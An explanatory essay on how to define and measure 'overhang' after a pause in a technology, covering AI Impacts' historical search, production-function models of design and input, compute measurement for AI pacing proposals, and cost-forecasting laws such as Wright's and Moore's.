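# How to measure progress and inputs when looking for overhang in the history of technology

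## What an overhang is and which measurements it needs

An overhang is a gap that opens when people hold a technology back while something it depends on keeps improving. The word is most common in debates about artificial intelligence, where the thing that keeps improving is the computer chip. Suppose governments banned all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years and then lifted the ban completely, while chip makers kept improving their chips. When the ban ended, AI developers could train new systems with far more computing power ("compute") than anyone had when it began, and they might make up much of the lost ground very quickly. Jeffrey Heninger set out this thought experiment in December 2023, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and looked for real cases like it in the history of technology. AI Impacts is a research group that studies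 how AI may develop and what people can learn about it from earlier technologies.

On a graph of such a history, the capability of the best AI systems would climb along a steady trend, stay flat during the ban, then climb much more steeply than before (or jump) until it met the old trendline, and continue along it. For a sense of scale, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, an analysis by Emberson for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Five years at that rate would multiply it by about 390. The growth rate reflects both better chips and more chips, and it comes from boom years for AI, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what chip makers would do during a ban.

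The question matters for policy because a pause followed by a leap could be worse than no pause. People who work on AI safety would have less time with the most capable models, and society would meet a new level of capability before it had adjusted to the old one. Heninger argues that if we knew catch-up growth would follow, it might be better not to pause and to hope that a shortage of compute keeps progress smooth. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take this to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a given level of capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to an outright pause, arguing that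 halting progress and resuming it later from a worse position looks like a "blunder". An overhang is one way the later position could be worse.

### Several meanings of one word

AI Impacts itself had used the word differently five years before Heninger wrote. Its *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software for them. The owners of that hardware could use it to run AI, so there would probably be a great many powerful systems soon after the first. If the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while. A hardware overhang in this sense can arise without anyone pausing anything. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a similar situation before the release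 of ChatGPT in November 2022, when factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and AI developers could use such chips for language models.

Zach Stein-Perlman proposed another meaning in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (September 2023). He defines overhang as the extent to which the leading AI companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were free to, especially by using more compute for training. He would measure it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. If a company's largest training run so far took 10^26 arithmetic operations and it could quickly move to a run of 10^28, its overhang would be two. This kind of overhang also doesn't require a ban, only that a company uses less compute than it could.

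Heninger defines overhang as the gap in capability that a pause leaves behind. Stein-Perlman measures an input instead, and the 2018 definition concerns the number of systems that could run at once. Heninger describes the gap both as the distance to where AI would be if the pause had never happened and as the distance to where it could be if the pause were completely lifted. These distances are equal only if developers can catch up in full, which is disputed.

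Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of a pause. Let C(t) be the level a technology would reach at time t on its old trend, and suppose a pause starting at time s holds it at C(s) for T years. In the catch-up model, developers return to the old trend soon after the pause ends, and the level is C(t) again. In the other model, progress resumes at its old rate and the level is C(t − T) from then on, so a five-year pause leaves the technology permanently five years behind. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not claim to know where. One could write the intermediate cases as C(t − (1 − k)T), where k runs from 0 (no overhang) to 1 (full overhang).

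On the day the pause ends, the distance to the old trendline is C(s + T) − C(s), whatever the value of k. A fall below trend is therefore evidence of a pause, but not of an overhang. Because k can be estimated only from growth in the years afterwards, it is more useful to define an overhang as the gap between what a technology does after being held back and what it could soon do with the inputs by then available. Stein-Perlman gives reasons to expect k to be less than 1 for AI. A training run of 10^28 operations would go better for a company that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better AI systems also speed up further progress by bringing in revenue, investment, talent and research tools, all of which a paused company would lack.

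In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Stein-Perlman reported that "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" had no consensus definition. He had recently seen researchers use several, and friends he asked gave different answers. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so whether there is enough hardware depends on the methods available at the time. If the field wanted one official definition, he would choose the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but his main advice was to avoid the term or define it at every use.

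A poll of friends is weak evidence, but the replies to the post support it. One reader listed seven things he called overhang, including the chance that researchers have missed easy improvements and the difference between the compute needed to build a system and the compute needed to run it. Another reader, commenting on *Cruxes for overhang*, estimated that OpenAI had trained its model GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight. In a reply on AI Impacts, one writer granted that "overhang" had referred to how little compute it takes to run a model, but thought this usage had become less common. Usage still varies. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) describes overhangs caused by advances in the models themselves, and suggests that a slowdown would usefully give the leading companies time to reduce them. A pause would therefore shrink an overhang in Thompson's sense but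 create one in Heninger's.

### Heninger's terms and his search

To look for overhangs outside AI, Heninger needed terms that would fit any technology. He observes that many technologies have one extremely important input, such as specialised chips for AI, engines for vehicles, or steel for large structures. Such a technology can advance because engineers improve its design, or because the input gets better and makes the technology easier to improve. In AI, this is the difference between algorithmic progress and hardware progress. An overhang can arise only if the technology stops improving while the input keeps improving.

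The pause must also be exogenous, meaning that its cause lies outside the technology, as with a war or a regulation. An endogenous pause comes from technical difficulty within the technology. Of all the graphs Heninger found, the one for optical cables looks most like the curve of the thought experiment, but its pause was endogenous. Most new generations of cable needed one significant design change, while one generation needed three at the same time, so the engineers took longer over it and gained more when they finished. A government considering a ban can learn little from this case, because no outside restriction caused the pause.

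Heninger openly left the definitions of "progress" and "input" loose. Progress could be a fall in average cost, a rise in the quantity produced, or an improvement in a measure specific to the technology, such as the speed of a vehicle. The input would usually be something very particular, but he was willing to count a whole society's general industrial capacity. He used a loose definition to catch as many candidates as possible. This is sensible for a first search, and it also makes a negative result more telling, since the result can't be blamed on a narrow definition. The drawback is that the result doesn't show which kind of overhang is absent, or how large an overhang would have had to be for him to see it.

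He drew on the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and on 21 case studies that his own group had gathered in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The database has 135 entries, most of which give both the average cost of a product and the quantity produced over time. The case studies cover 38 trends, from the spans of bridges to the energy of particle accelerators, and most of these trends record only the best performance to date. He looked at several hundred graphs in all, first checking each for a clear trend, a pause, rapid growth and a return to the trend. When a graph had this shape, he looked into the cause, and he would count the case as an overhang only if something external had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery. He also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised, such as alcohol in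 the United States, for which he could not find the cost data he wanted.

He answers "No" to the question in his title. Only the land speed record combined an exogenous pause with faster growth afterwards. It stalled in 1939 and rose sharply in the 1960s, once cars had jet engines, but did not quite regain its old trend. Many other series had pauses followed by similar or slower growth, and many had no clear trend at all.

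AI Impacts chose case studies of trends that looked likely to contain sudden jumps, so they are not a random sample. That should have made sudden recoveries easier to find, but Heninger still found hardly any, and where a jump did occur, accelerating growth was more likely to precede it than a pause. However, Heninger does not count the exogenous pauses during which the input kept improving, so we can't tell how often such a pause leads to an overhang. One near miss among fifty such pauses would be strong evidence against overhangs, but one among three would be hardly any evidence at all. Screening by shape can also miss partial overhangs, because an overhang with k at 0.3, say, produces a modest quickening that never reaches the old trend line and is easy to overlook in a noisy series.

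Heninger calls his explanations for the result more speculative. Bans tend to last because the coalition that was strong enough to pass one is still there when it is due to expire, and a ban that does end usually leaves stricter rules than existed before. A ban also dispels the hype that a young technology depends on for money and talent, and the hype is unlikely to return in full when the ban ends. He adds that the input itself may improve more slowly once a major customer has stopped buying.

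Unlike the other points, the one about lasting bans concerns whether a pause ends, not what happens when it does. It helps explain why there are so few historical cases, but it should not much reassure a government that has set an end date and means to keep it. Heninger concludes that an overhang remains plausible and worth worrying about but should not be the default expectation, and that AI progress after a ban would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

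### What a study has to fix

A search for overhang must first settle how it measures progress, because the choice can decide whether it finds sudden growth. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about seven thousand years ahead of its previous trend. It found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives from the same weapons, though the evidence there is weak.

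An overhang requires the input to have kept improving during the pause, so the input needs its own series of measurements that runs through the pause. Heninger's collections mostly lack such a series; he considered inputs only afterwards, to help explain a curve. Current proposals for slowing AI have had to be more exact about inputs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, point out that any real slowdown must cut an input to AI development or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. The inputs they list include compute for training, compute for experiments, and human and automated labour. They propose measuring compute in hours of chip time, weighted by chip quality and converted into a single unit. This accounts for improvements in each chip, which a simple count would miss, as well as the number of chips made, which the speed of the best chip wouldn't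 show.

Identifying an overhang also requires an estimate of the earlier trend. AI Impacts expresses a jump as the number of years by which it came early. If a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new value of 800 is a hundred years' progress in five, and so 95 years early. The result depends on which trend line is fitted. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships has eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none of more than ten years if one fits a hyperbola. In an overhang, the recovery has to be faster than the old trend and lead back towards it, and both conditions depend on the fitted line.

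Finally, the historian needs to know when the pause began and what caused it, which is harder to establish than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates rules that restrict AI companies' inputs or methods from rules that make them hold finished models longer before release. Under a release delay, the companies' capabilities keep growing, but the public doesn't see it. A historian who had only the released models to go by would see a pause and then perhaps a leap, the pattern Heninger looked for, even though development had never stopped. The start date also affects the trend line, which the historian fits to the years before the pause. If a technology was already slowing for technical reasons when a ban arrived, a line fitted to its best years will exaggerate how much progress the ban prevented, and therefore the size of the overhang.

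## What it means for an input to limit progress

How large an overhang can be depends on how much a technology gains from better inputs alone. Economists describe such relationships with a production function, which gives the output for each combination of inputs. *Production functions*, a section of an online economics textbook, uses the example of a farmer who harvests 37.3 bushels of grain by working five hours a day and 40.6 by working six. The extra output from one more unit of an input is called its marginal product, so the marginal product of the sixth hour of labour is 3.3 bushels. The first hour adds 17 bushels. If she could work around the clock, each of the last eight hours would add only half a bushel, because her amount of land is fixed and limits the harvest.

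When the farmer replaces her horses with a tractor, six hours of work produce 50.7 bushels. The textbook treats this as a change in technology, which raises output for any number of hours, but one could equally count the tractor as a better input. Historians face the same choice whenever they separate a technology's design from the things it uses, and they have to choose consistently throughout a study.

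### Three forms and a five-year pause

Let P be the level a technology has reached, D the quality of its design, and I the quality-adjusted amount of its main input. The effect of a pause depends on how easily a larger I can make up for a lower D. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent.

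In the additive form, P = (D + I)/2, an extra unit of input always makes up for a missing unit of design, and the elasticity of substitution is infinite. In the form P = √(D·I), the elasticity is one, and a one percent rise in either D or I raises P by about half a percent, regardless of the level of the other. In the form P = min(D, I), P equals the smaller of the two, and the elasticity is zero. A bicycle maker with ten frames and thirty pairs of wheels can build ten bicycles, and more wheels won't help. All three forms belong to one family, P = [(D^ρ + I^ρ)/2]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity. The square root and the minimum are the limits of this formula as σ approaches one and zero.

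Suppose design (D) and the input (I) both equal 1 when a government imposes a five-year pause. The input keeps improving by 30% a year and reaches 3.71. Design would have improved by 20% a year and reached 2.49, but the pause keeps it at 1. P also stays at 1 during the pause, because nobody may build anything better. On the day the pause ends, builders can combine the old design with the improved input.

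| Elasticity | Form | P when the pause ends | P without a pause | Years of the old trend regained at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | (D + I)/2 | 2.36 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| 2 | [(√D + √I)/2]² | 2.14 | 3.07 | 3.4 |
| 1 | √(D·I) | 1.93 | 3.04 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 2DI/(D + I) | 1.58 | 2.98 | 2.1 |
| 0 | min(D, I) | 1.00 | 2.49 | 0 |

The last column gives the point on the old trend that P reaches on the first day. A value of 2.9 means the technology is where it would have been 2.9 years into the pause if there had been no ban. Without a pause, four of the five forms give almost the same result, between 2.98 and 3.10. A historian would find it hard to tell these four apart by fitting them to the years of steady growth, but the jump after the pause recovers between two fifths and three quarters of the lost time, depending on the form.

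In the square-root form, the fraction of the pause that builders recover at once equals the fraction of earlier growth, measured in logarithms, that came from the input. Here that fraction is ln 1.3 / (ln 1.3 + ln 1.2), or 59%. A technology whose past growth came mostly from better design would therefore show only a small jump, even if its input improved a great deal.

The assumption that design stands still is strong, because engineers might keep working on paper or with small systems that the ban allows. If design still improved by 10% a year, D would reach 1.61 by the end of the pause, and P would jump to 1.61 in the min case and to 2.45 in the square-root case. Part of that jump would come from design improvements that had gone unused during the pause, so a historian should not credit all of it to the input.

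### Was the input binding before the pause?

The min case gives no jump in the table because design and input were equally scarce at the start. If designers instead already know how to use five times as much input as they can get, D is 5 and I is 1, so P is still 1 before the pause. Five years later, the input has reached 3.71 and design is still at 5, so P jumps to 3.71 on the first day after the pause. Without a pause, D would have risen to 12.4, but the input would still have limited P to 3.71, so the technology catches up in full.

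In both versions the elasticity is zero, the input grows at the same rate, and the input is indispensable, since P would be zero without it. The versions differ only in how much spare design there was when the pause began. If D is 2, the result lies between the two, and P jumps to 2 and stops there because a little over two and a half years of input growth use up the spare design. A historian therefore has to show, beyond an input's importance, that it was binding before the pause, meaning that more of it alone would have raised progress, and that there was enough spare design to absorb what arrived during the pause.

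Heninger chose his inputs for their importance, but one reader who commented on AI Impacts' search thought this missed the main point. The reader argued that the rate-limiting step, the last obstacle to a technology, is what matters, and that every technology has a surplus of whatever isn't the last obstacle. "Flying cars are in aluminum overhang," the reader wrote. Aircraft makers need aluminium and can buy plenty of it, but more of it would not produce flying cars.

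It can be hard to identify the binding input even in a famous case. The same reader describes the steam engine as a toy of the ancient world that needed wealth, mathematics, iron-making and physics before James Watt and his contemporaries could overcome the last hurdle. On this account, their design was the binding factor. Azar (2021), in *Moore's Law and Economic Growth*, remarks that Watt had worked on steam engines for 15 years before high-precision machine tools made them efficient enough to sell, which makes the tools the binding input. Azar's version is closer to what a historian of overhang should look for, because it identifies a design, an input and a delay between them. It would be stronger with evidence that an existing engine performed better as soon as someone fitted it with better-machined parts.

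Stein-Perlman proposes a similar test for AI in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. He asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if it had been trained in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If it would have been nearly as good, 2018 methods could already have used far more compute than they were given, and compute was limiting progress. If it would have been much weaker, progress also depended on design improvements made after 2018. He doesn't answer the question, and he doubts that history offers a great analogue, which would be a case where an input grew steadily until something external paused its growth.

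This distinction also affects what we can infer about AI from Heninger's negative result. In a comment on his post, an AI Impacts reader expected many technologies to show no hardware overhang because research into the technology is the bottleneck, whereas for AI the bottleneck might be compute. If so, the historical cases would resemble the min case with no spare design, and AI would resemble the one with D at 5. The reader gave no evidence for either half of this claim, but the possibility is a serious objection to treating hundreds of graphs as one sample, because technologies in which design was the bottleneck would show no jump whatever happened to their inputs.

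### Does an overhang need a low elasticity?

Some discussions of AI have tied overhang to the elasticity of substitution. On this view, making one input cheaper creates an overhang if the elasticity is below one, but the concept makes little sense if the inputs are substitutes, because they merely take each other's place. When inputs are complements, more of one raises the return to improving the other, so progress in one creates an opportunity for the other.

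The claim is right if "overhang" means an unused surplus. When the pause ends in the min case, 2.71 of the 3.71 units of input are idle. A 10% improvement in design then raises P by the full 10%, because it puts some of that idle input to use. The same improvement raises P by 4.9% in the square-root form and 2.1% in the additive form.

The claim fails if an overhang means an immediate jump in capability. When design and input start out equal, the jump grows with the elasticity, from zero when the two can't replace each other at all (the min case) to its largest when they are perfect substitutes. Spare design would bring the jump back even in the min case, so a low elasticity doesn't rule one out. An elasticity below one does put a ceiling on P. With an elasticity of 0.5 and design at 1, P can never exceed 2, no matter how long the pause lasts or how good the input becomes. With an elasticity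 of one or more, there is no ceiling.

The jump matters more to a government considering a pause, because a jump would leave people no time to adjust. An idle surplus leads to fast growth only if designers then improve the design faster than they used to. If the design improves at its old rate of 20% a year while the input keeps growing at 30%, P also grows at 20% and the surplus keeps getting larger. The surplus gives designers a reason to hurry, but it does not make the design problem easier.

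An algebra mistake can also assign the surplus to the wrong input. One statement of the argument starts from min(a, b), doubles the productivity of a, and writes the result as min(a/2, b). The correct form is min(2a, b). Acemoglu (2016), in *Economic Growth Lectures 12 and 13*, uses the standard notation for such a change, F(L, AH), in which the technology A multiplies the factor H. If a and b are both 1, the wrong formula cuts output to one half, makes a the bottleneck, and leaves b in surplus. The correct formula keeps output at 1, makes b the bottleneck, and leaves a in surplus. In AI, this means better chips leave spare computing power and make design more valuable.

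The corrected version agrees with the general theory. Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, shows that making one of two factors more productive shifts relative demand towards that factor if the elasticity of substitution between them is above one. If the elasticity is below one, relative demand shifts towards the other factor. A surplus of the improved input is the extreme case of this second result.

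### Price, quantity and physical performance

The input figure of 3.71 has no unit, and a real study would have to choose one. Price is often the easiest measure to find. If the price of a given amount of input falls by 23% a year, the same money buys 30% more each year, and after five years it buys 3.71 times as much. Price is a reliable measure here only if builders spend as much after the pause as before. If investors lost interest and spending halved, builders could afford only 1.86 units, and P in the square-root case would be 1.36 instead of 1.93.

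Prices also respond to the pause itself. When a ban removes a large group of buyers, sellers may have to cut their prices to find others, and the price series then shows an improvement that did not come from engineering. In the min case, an idle unit of input adds nothing to P, so the builders of the paused technology would pay nothing for one more. A historian who relied on price alone could mistake a collapse in demand for rapid progress in the input.

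The quantity available fits the definition of overhang more closely, since it is what builders could use. It has to be adjusted for quality, as Larsen and Dean's measure of compute is. It also has to include only what the builders in question could get, since they may have to wait for an input that already exists, as private car builders did for jet engines.

Physical performance can matter even when price and quantity don't. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Azar gives the example of a car designed to weigh at most 4,000 pounds. A half-pound navigation device and a two-pound electronic control unit fit easily, but a 5,500-pound supercomputer would not fit even if it were free. In Azar's model, each feasible set of components is a recipe with its own productivity. The car example uses the min form within each recipe, but producers can switch recipes, and better physical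 properties make new recipes possible.

Such a limit works as a threshold. Suppose a car has room for 100 pounds of computer and the supercomputer loses half its weight every 18 months. It will fit after almost nine years, and until then the weight loss won't improve the car. A five-year pause in car design that began in the first year would end before the computer fit, so it would leave no overhang. If the pause began in the sixth year, the computer would become light enough during it, and car makers could make a sudden gain when it ended. The input would improve at the same rate in both cases.

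Azar's model has the same discontinuity for a single industry, where a small change in weight can cause a large change in output. Across many industries with different limits, the effect becomes smooth because some industry is always close to its threshold. This is a reason to look for overhangs in single technologies. Azar also estimates that the shrinking of electronic components accounted for between 11.74% and 18.63% of United States productivity growth from 1960 to 2019, not counting the gains from faster chips and larger memories. These estimates depend heavily on the model, including its assumption about how productive each new combination is. Even so, they suggest that size and weight can account for a good part of an input's effect, a part that a series for speed or price would not show separately.

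### One input, two opposite elasticities

Changing the unit can even turn an estimate of substitution into one of complementarity. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how AI companies produce better algorithms from compute and the work of researchers. This production function differs from the one for P above because its output is progress in D. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If companies buy much more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and researchers are substitutes.

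Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured the input as raw compute. They then measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant. This gave an estimate of −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Relative to wages, compute had become much cheaper, but near-frontier experiments had become more expensive because the largest models had grown so quickly.

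The data can't show which unit is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong as a result. Their figures for wages and the mix of chips also involve guesswork. The study is better evidence that the choice of unit matters than it is for either elasticity estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes training compute from experiment compute and notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour. Its own model simply assumes an elasticity between zero and one across research tasks.

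If compute is measured in the second unit, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, the gain from a pause depends on how large a company makes its models afterwards. Suppose a company has 3.71 times as much compute when the pause ends. If it keeps its models at the old size, it can run 3.71 times as many near-frontier experiments. If it immediately makes its models 3.71 times as large, it can run no more than before. The company can use the surplus for larger models or for faster research on design, but it can't use the same chips for both.

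### Growth after the first day

Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of a pause. In one, progress returns to the underlying curve afterward, and in the other it resumes at the old rate. The min form can produce both. With D at 5, P returns immediately to the curve. With D and I both at 1, design is binding, P resumes its growth of 20% a year, and the technology stays five years behind permanently. In the square-root form, P jumps to 1.93 and then grows at its old rate of about 25% a year. It remains at 63% of the level it would have had, or about two years behind. In the comments on AI Impacts' search, a reader who defended the idea of overhang expected a similar pattern, with unusually rapid change just after a pause from 2030 to 2035 but less total progress by 2040 than without the pause.

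Stein-Perlman's second pair of models is about spending. In one, developers can efficiently turn large sums of money into training compute, and capability depends only on that compute. In the other, paying for a training run much larger than any previous one brings almost no benefit. Compute limits progress in the first model, where existing designs could use much more of it, while something else limits progress in the second. He again thinks the truth is somewhere between the two.

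His point that developers learn from each step affects the jump even when the input is binding. Suppose each project takes half a year and can use at most 1.5 times as much input as the largest project before it. With D at 5, P then reaches 1.5 after six months and 2.25 after a year, instead of going from 1 to 3.71 on the first day. The input keeps growing by 30% a year in the meantime, so P takes two and a half years to get back to the old curve. Growth of 125% a year would still be very fast, but it gives people more warning than a jump. A historian with yearly data could also see it as catch-up growth, which would be hard if a jump filled a single data point.

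The loss is permanent if design depends on working at scale. In a note to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman says that some improvements in algorithms become possible, or become the best choice, only at larger scales. A ban on large training runs would hold these back too, and researchers could not make up for them by thinking harder about small models. He also doubts that a company under such a ban would shift staff and money to algorithms and make faster progress there, because he expects it would already have been doing that work. Both points make it less likely that design would advance enough during a pause to allow a full catch-up afterward.

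### When the pause slows the input

All these figures assume that the input improves at the same rate with or without a pause. Heninger's warning that it may improve more slowly when a major customer stops buying applies to AI. As he notes in AI Impacts' search, AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI.

According to Acemoglu's 2024 lectures, whether a technology is profitable to develop depends on the price of the goods it helps produce and the size of its market. A ban would probably reduce both for a specialised input, since fewer people would buy it and the remaining buyers might pay less. Acemoglu's model concerns skilled and unskilled workers and doesn't include bans, so it supports the direction of the effect in Heninger's objection but doesn't provide an estimate of its size.

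If the input in the square-root case grows by 10% a year during the pause instead of 30%, it reaches 1.61 instead of 3.71, and P is 1.27 when the pause ends instead of 1.93. The level without a pause is still 3.04, because the input would have kept its usual customers and grown by 30% a year. Builders therefore regain about one year of the old trend at once instead of almost three. In the min case with spare design, P jumps to 1.61, which regains a little under two years of the old trend instead of all five, even though the input was binding throughout.

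The slowdown might take time to start, since manufacturers will have planned and paid for their next products before the ban. If the input grew by 30% for two years and by 10% for the other three, it would reach 2.25, P would be 1.50, and builders would regain a little under two years. A short pause could therefore leave more of an overhang per year of delay than a long one. Manufacturers might also keep investing through the ban if they believed it would end on time, but they would not if they expected an extension.

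How far the objection applies depends on the paused technology's share of the input's market. Heninger points out that extremely fast cars account for effectively none of the demand for jet engines, so a halt in record attempts could not slow the engines' development. In his closest historical case, then, the input was unusually independent of the technology that used it. AI accounts for a much larger share of the demand for the chips it depends on, so a pause in AI would leave a smaller overhang than the record cars suggest, if the two cases were alike in everything else.

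## Average cost as the measure of progress: long data series and a wartime test

More historical data exists for average cost than for any other measure of progress, and average cost can be used to compare products as different as beer and transistors. Many of the graphs in Heninger's search came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Economists have also used this database to test two simple rules, one in which cost falls with time and another in which it falls with the total quantity produced. The rules fit ordinary years about equally well, but if production pauses, only the first predicts that cost will keep falling.

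### What the database covers

Béla Nagy and his collaborators built the database from research articles, government reports, market research and personal communications. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) covers 62 technologies from it, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few consumer goods. Each series gives the inflation-adjusted unit cost and the quantity produced each year for 10 to 39 years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) adds a few more sources and uses 66 cost series, ranging from 8 years (sorbitol, a sweetener) to 79 years (American milk). Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) is a public copy of these series and spans 1929 to 2013.

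The researchers used whatever series they could find, so the collection is not representative of technologies in general. It leans heavily towards chemicals, and many of the chemical series end around 1970 because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Rates of progress vary widely. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, while the price of coal has moved up and down for 150 years without a long-term trend. Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant fall in cost for 13 of their 66 technologies, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. These 13 are of little use for studying overhang, because they have no downward trend that costs could return to.

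Many of the "costs" are prices. Farmer and Lafond describe most of their series as costs and a few as prices. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), which takes nearly all its products from the same list, says that unit costs are often unavailable and that the data are then prices. The difference matters when profit margins change. A company that expects its costs to fall may sell below cost at first to win customers, so its prices fall more slowly than its costs. After a pause, sellers could charge impatient buyers far more than the product costs to make, and a historian with only prices might miss a large fall in cost.

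Average cost also misses changes in quality. Television sets improved greatly over the years in the database, but a series for the cost of one set does not distinguish better sets from worse ones. An overhang that took the form of better sets at the old price would not appear in it.

The most serious limitation for a study of pauses is that a complete ban leaves no price to record. If nobody makes or sells the product, the ban appears in a cost series as missing years, not as the flat line of Heninger's thought experiment. Nagy and colleagues accepted only series with at least ten years of data and no gaps, so they would have dropped a banned technology or kept only the years on one side of the ban. Illegal sales sometimes continue, as they did during Prohibition in the United States, but the prices include the expense of avoiding the police. To find overhangs after complete bans, researchers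 therefore have to look for gaps in the data and compare the last legal price before each gap with the first one after it. A search for flat lines will find only partial pauses, in which some producers carried on, and even these are scarce in the data Nagy and colleagues used, because annual output rarely falls much.

### Two laws that fit the same data

The older of the two rules comes from Theodore Wright, who observed in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane falls as a factory builds more of them. If y is the cost of one unit and x is cumulative output, Wright's law is

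y = B·x^(−w),

where B and w are positive constants. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Economists often explain the law by learning: workers and managers find better methods as they go along, and x stands in for their experience.

Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip maker Intel, about the number of transistors on a chip. Its general form applies to the cost of any technology and uses only the date t:

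y = B·e^(−mt),

where m is the rate at which the cost falls and B is again a constant, with a different value. Nothing that producers do affects the cost under this law, and it falls by the same share every year whether they make a million units or none.

The two laws look like rival theories, but in 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that they can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose cumulative output grows at a constant rate g, so that x = A·e^(gt). Solving for the date gives t = ln(x/A)/g. If we put this into Moore's law, we get

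y = B·e^(−m·ln(x/A)/g) = B·(x/A)^(−m/g).

This is Wright's law with an exponent of w = m/g. As long as output grows at a constant rate, the logarithm of cost falls along a straight line when plotted against either time or the logarithm of cumulative output. More years of the same growth won't help decide between the laws, however precise the measurements are.

Nagy and colleagues found that this is close to what happens. Cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every one of their series, and their direct estimates of w nearly matched m/g. Lafond and colleagues confirmed the match on their 51 products. Their table also shows that the resulting exponents can be odd. For milk, the proxy for cost fell by about 2% a year while cumulative output grew by about 0.7% a year, and the estimated exponent is −2.6. Taken literally, this means that doubling cumulative output would cut the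 cost by five sixths. A doubling would take about a century at that pace, and it's much more plausible that dairy farming improved for reasons that had little to do with how much milk had already been produced.

Cumulative output grows so steadily partly because it is a sum. A bad year lowers annual output but still adds to the total, which already contains many earlier years. For example, the yearly growth rate of primary magnesium output had a standard deviation of 0.63 (in logarithms), against 0.21 for cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing, in which the variance of cumulative growth is roughly tanh(g/2) times the variance of output growth, where g is the average growth rate of output. If output grows by about 20% a year, that factor is around a tenth. Experience and time can therefore be hard to separate even in data from an industry whose output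 fluctuated widely.

### Forecasting tests

If two laws fit the past equally well, one of them might still predict better. Nagy and colleagues tested this by hindcasting. They chose a year in a series, fitted each law only to the data before it, and compared the forecasts with the costs that followed. They repeated this for every possible year in all 62 series. The five laws were Wright's, Moore's, a version of Wright's with a one-year lag, one based on annual output, and one that combined annual and cumulative output. Together they gave 37,745 forecasting errors.

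Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error started between 0.16 and 0.19 for every formula and grew by about 0.025 a year, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years. The error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Wright's law had an advantage because it predicts cost from a given cumulative output, which a real forecaster would have to predict first.

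A sixth formula, which the economist William Nordhaus had studied, contained both time and cumulative output. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. The formula was meant to estimate how much of a fall in cost came from time and how much from cumulative output, so its erratic forecasts are a reason to doubt that we can learn this from such series.

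Farmer and Lafond tested only Moore's law, but they analysed its forecast errors more carefully. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up over time. They used 53 technologies, based each forecast on only the five latest yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with time much as their formula predicted, once they accounted for similarity between shocks in neighbouring years. They noticed several clear breaks in trend, but these weren't large or common enough to spoil the forecasts. This is consistent with Heninger's impression that dramatic recoveries are rare, but it is little evidence about bans, because the series mostly could not show them.

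Lafond and colleagues then tested Wright's law in the same way. They assumed that the change in cost each year depends on the growth in cumulative output, again fitted the law to five yearly changes, and used the actual later output to make the forecasts. The two laws usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts at those horizons. It did not do better because, mathematically, it can clearly beat Moore's law only if the growth of cumulative output varies a good deal from year to year.

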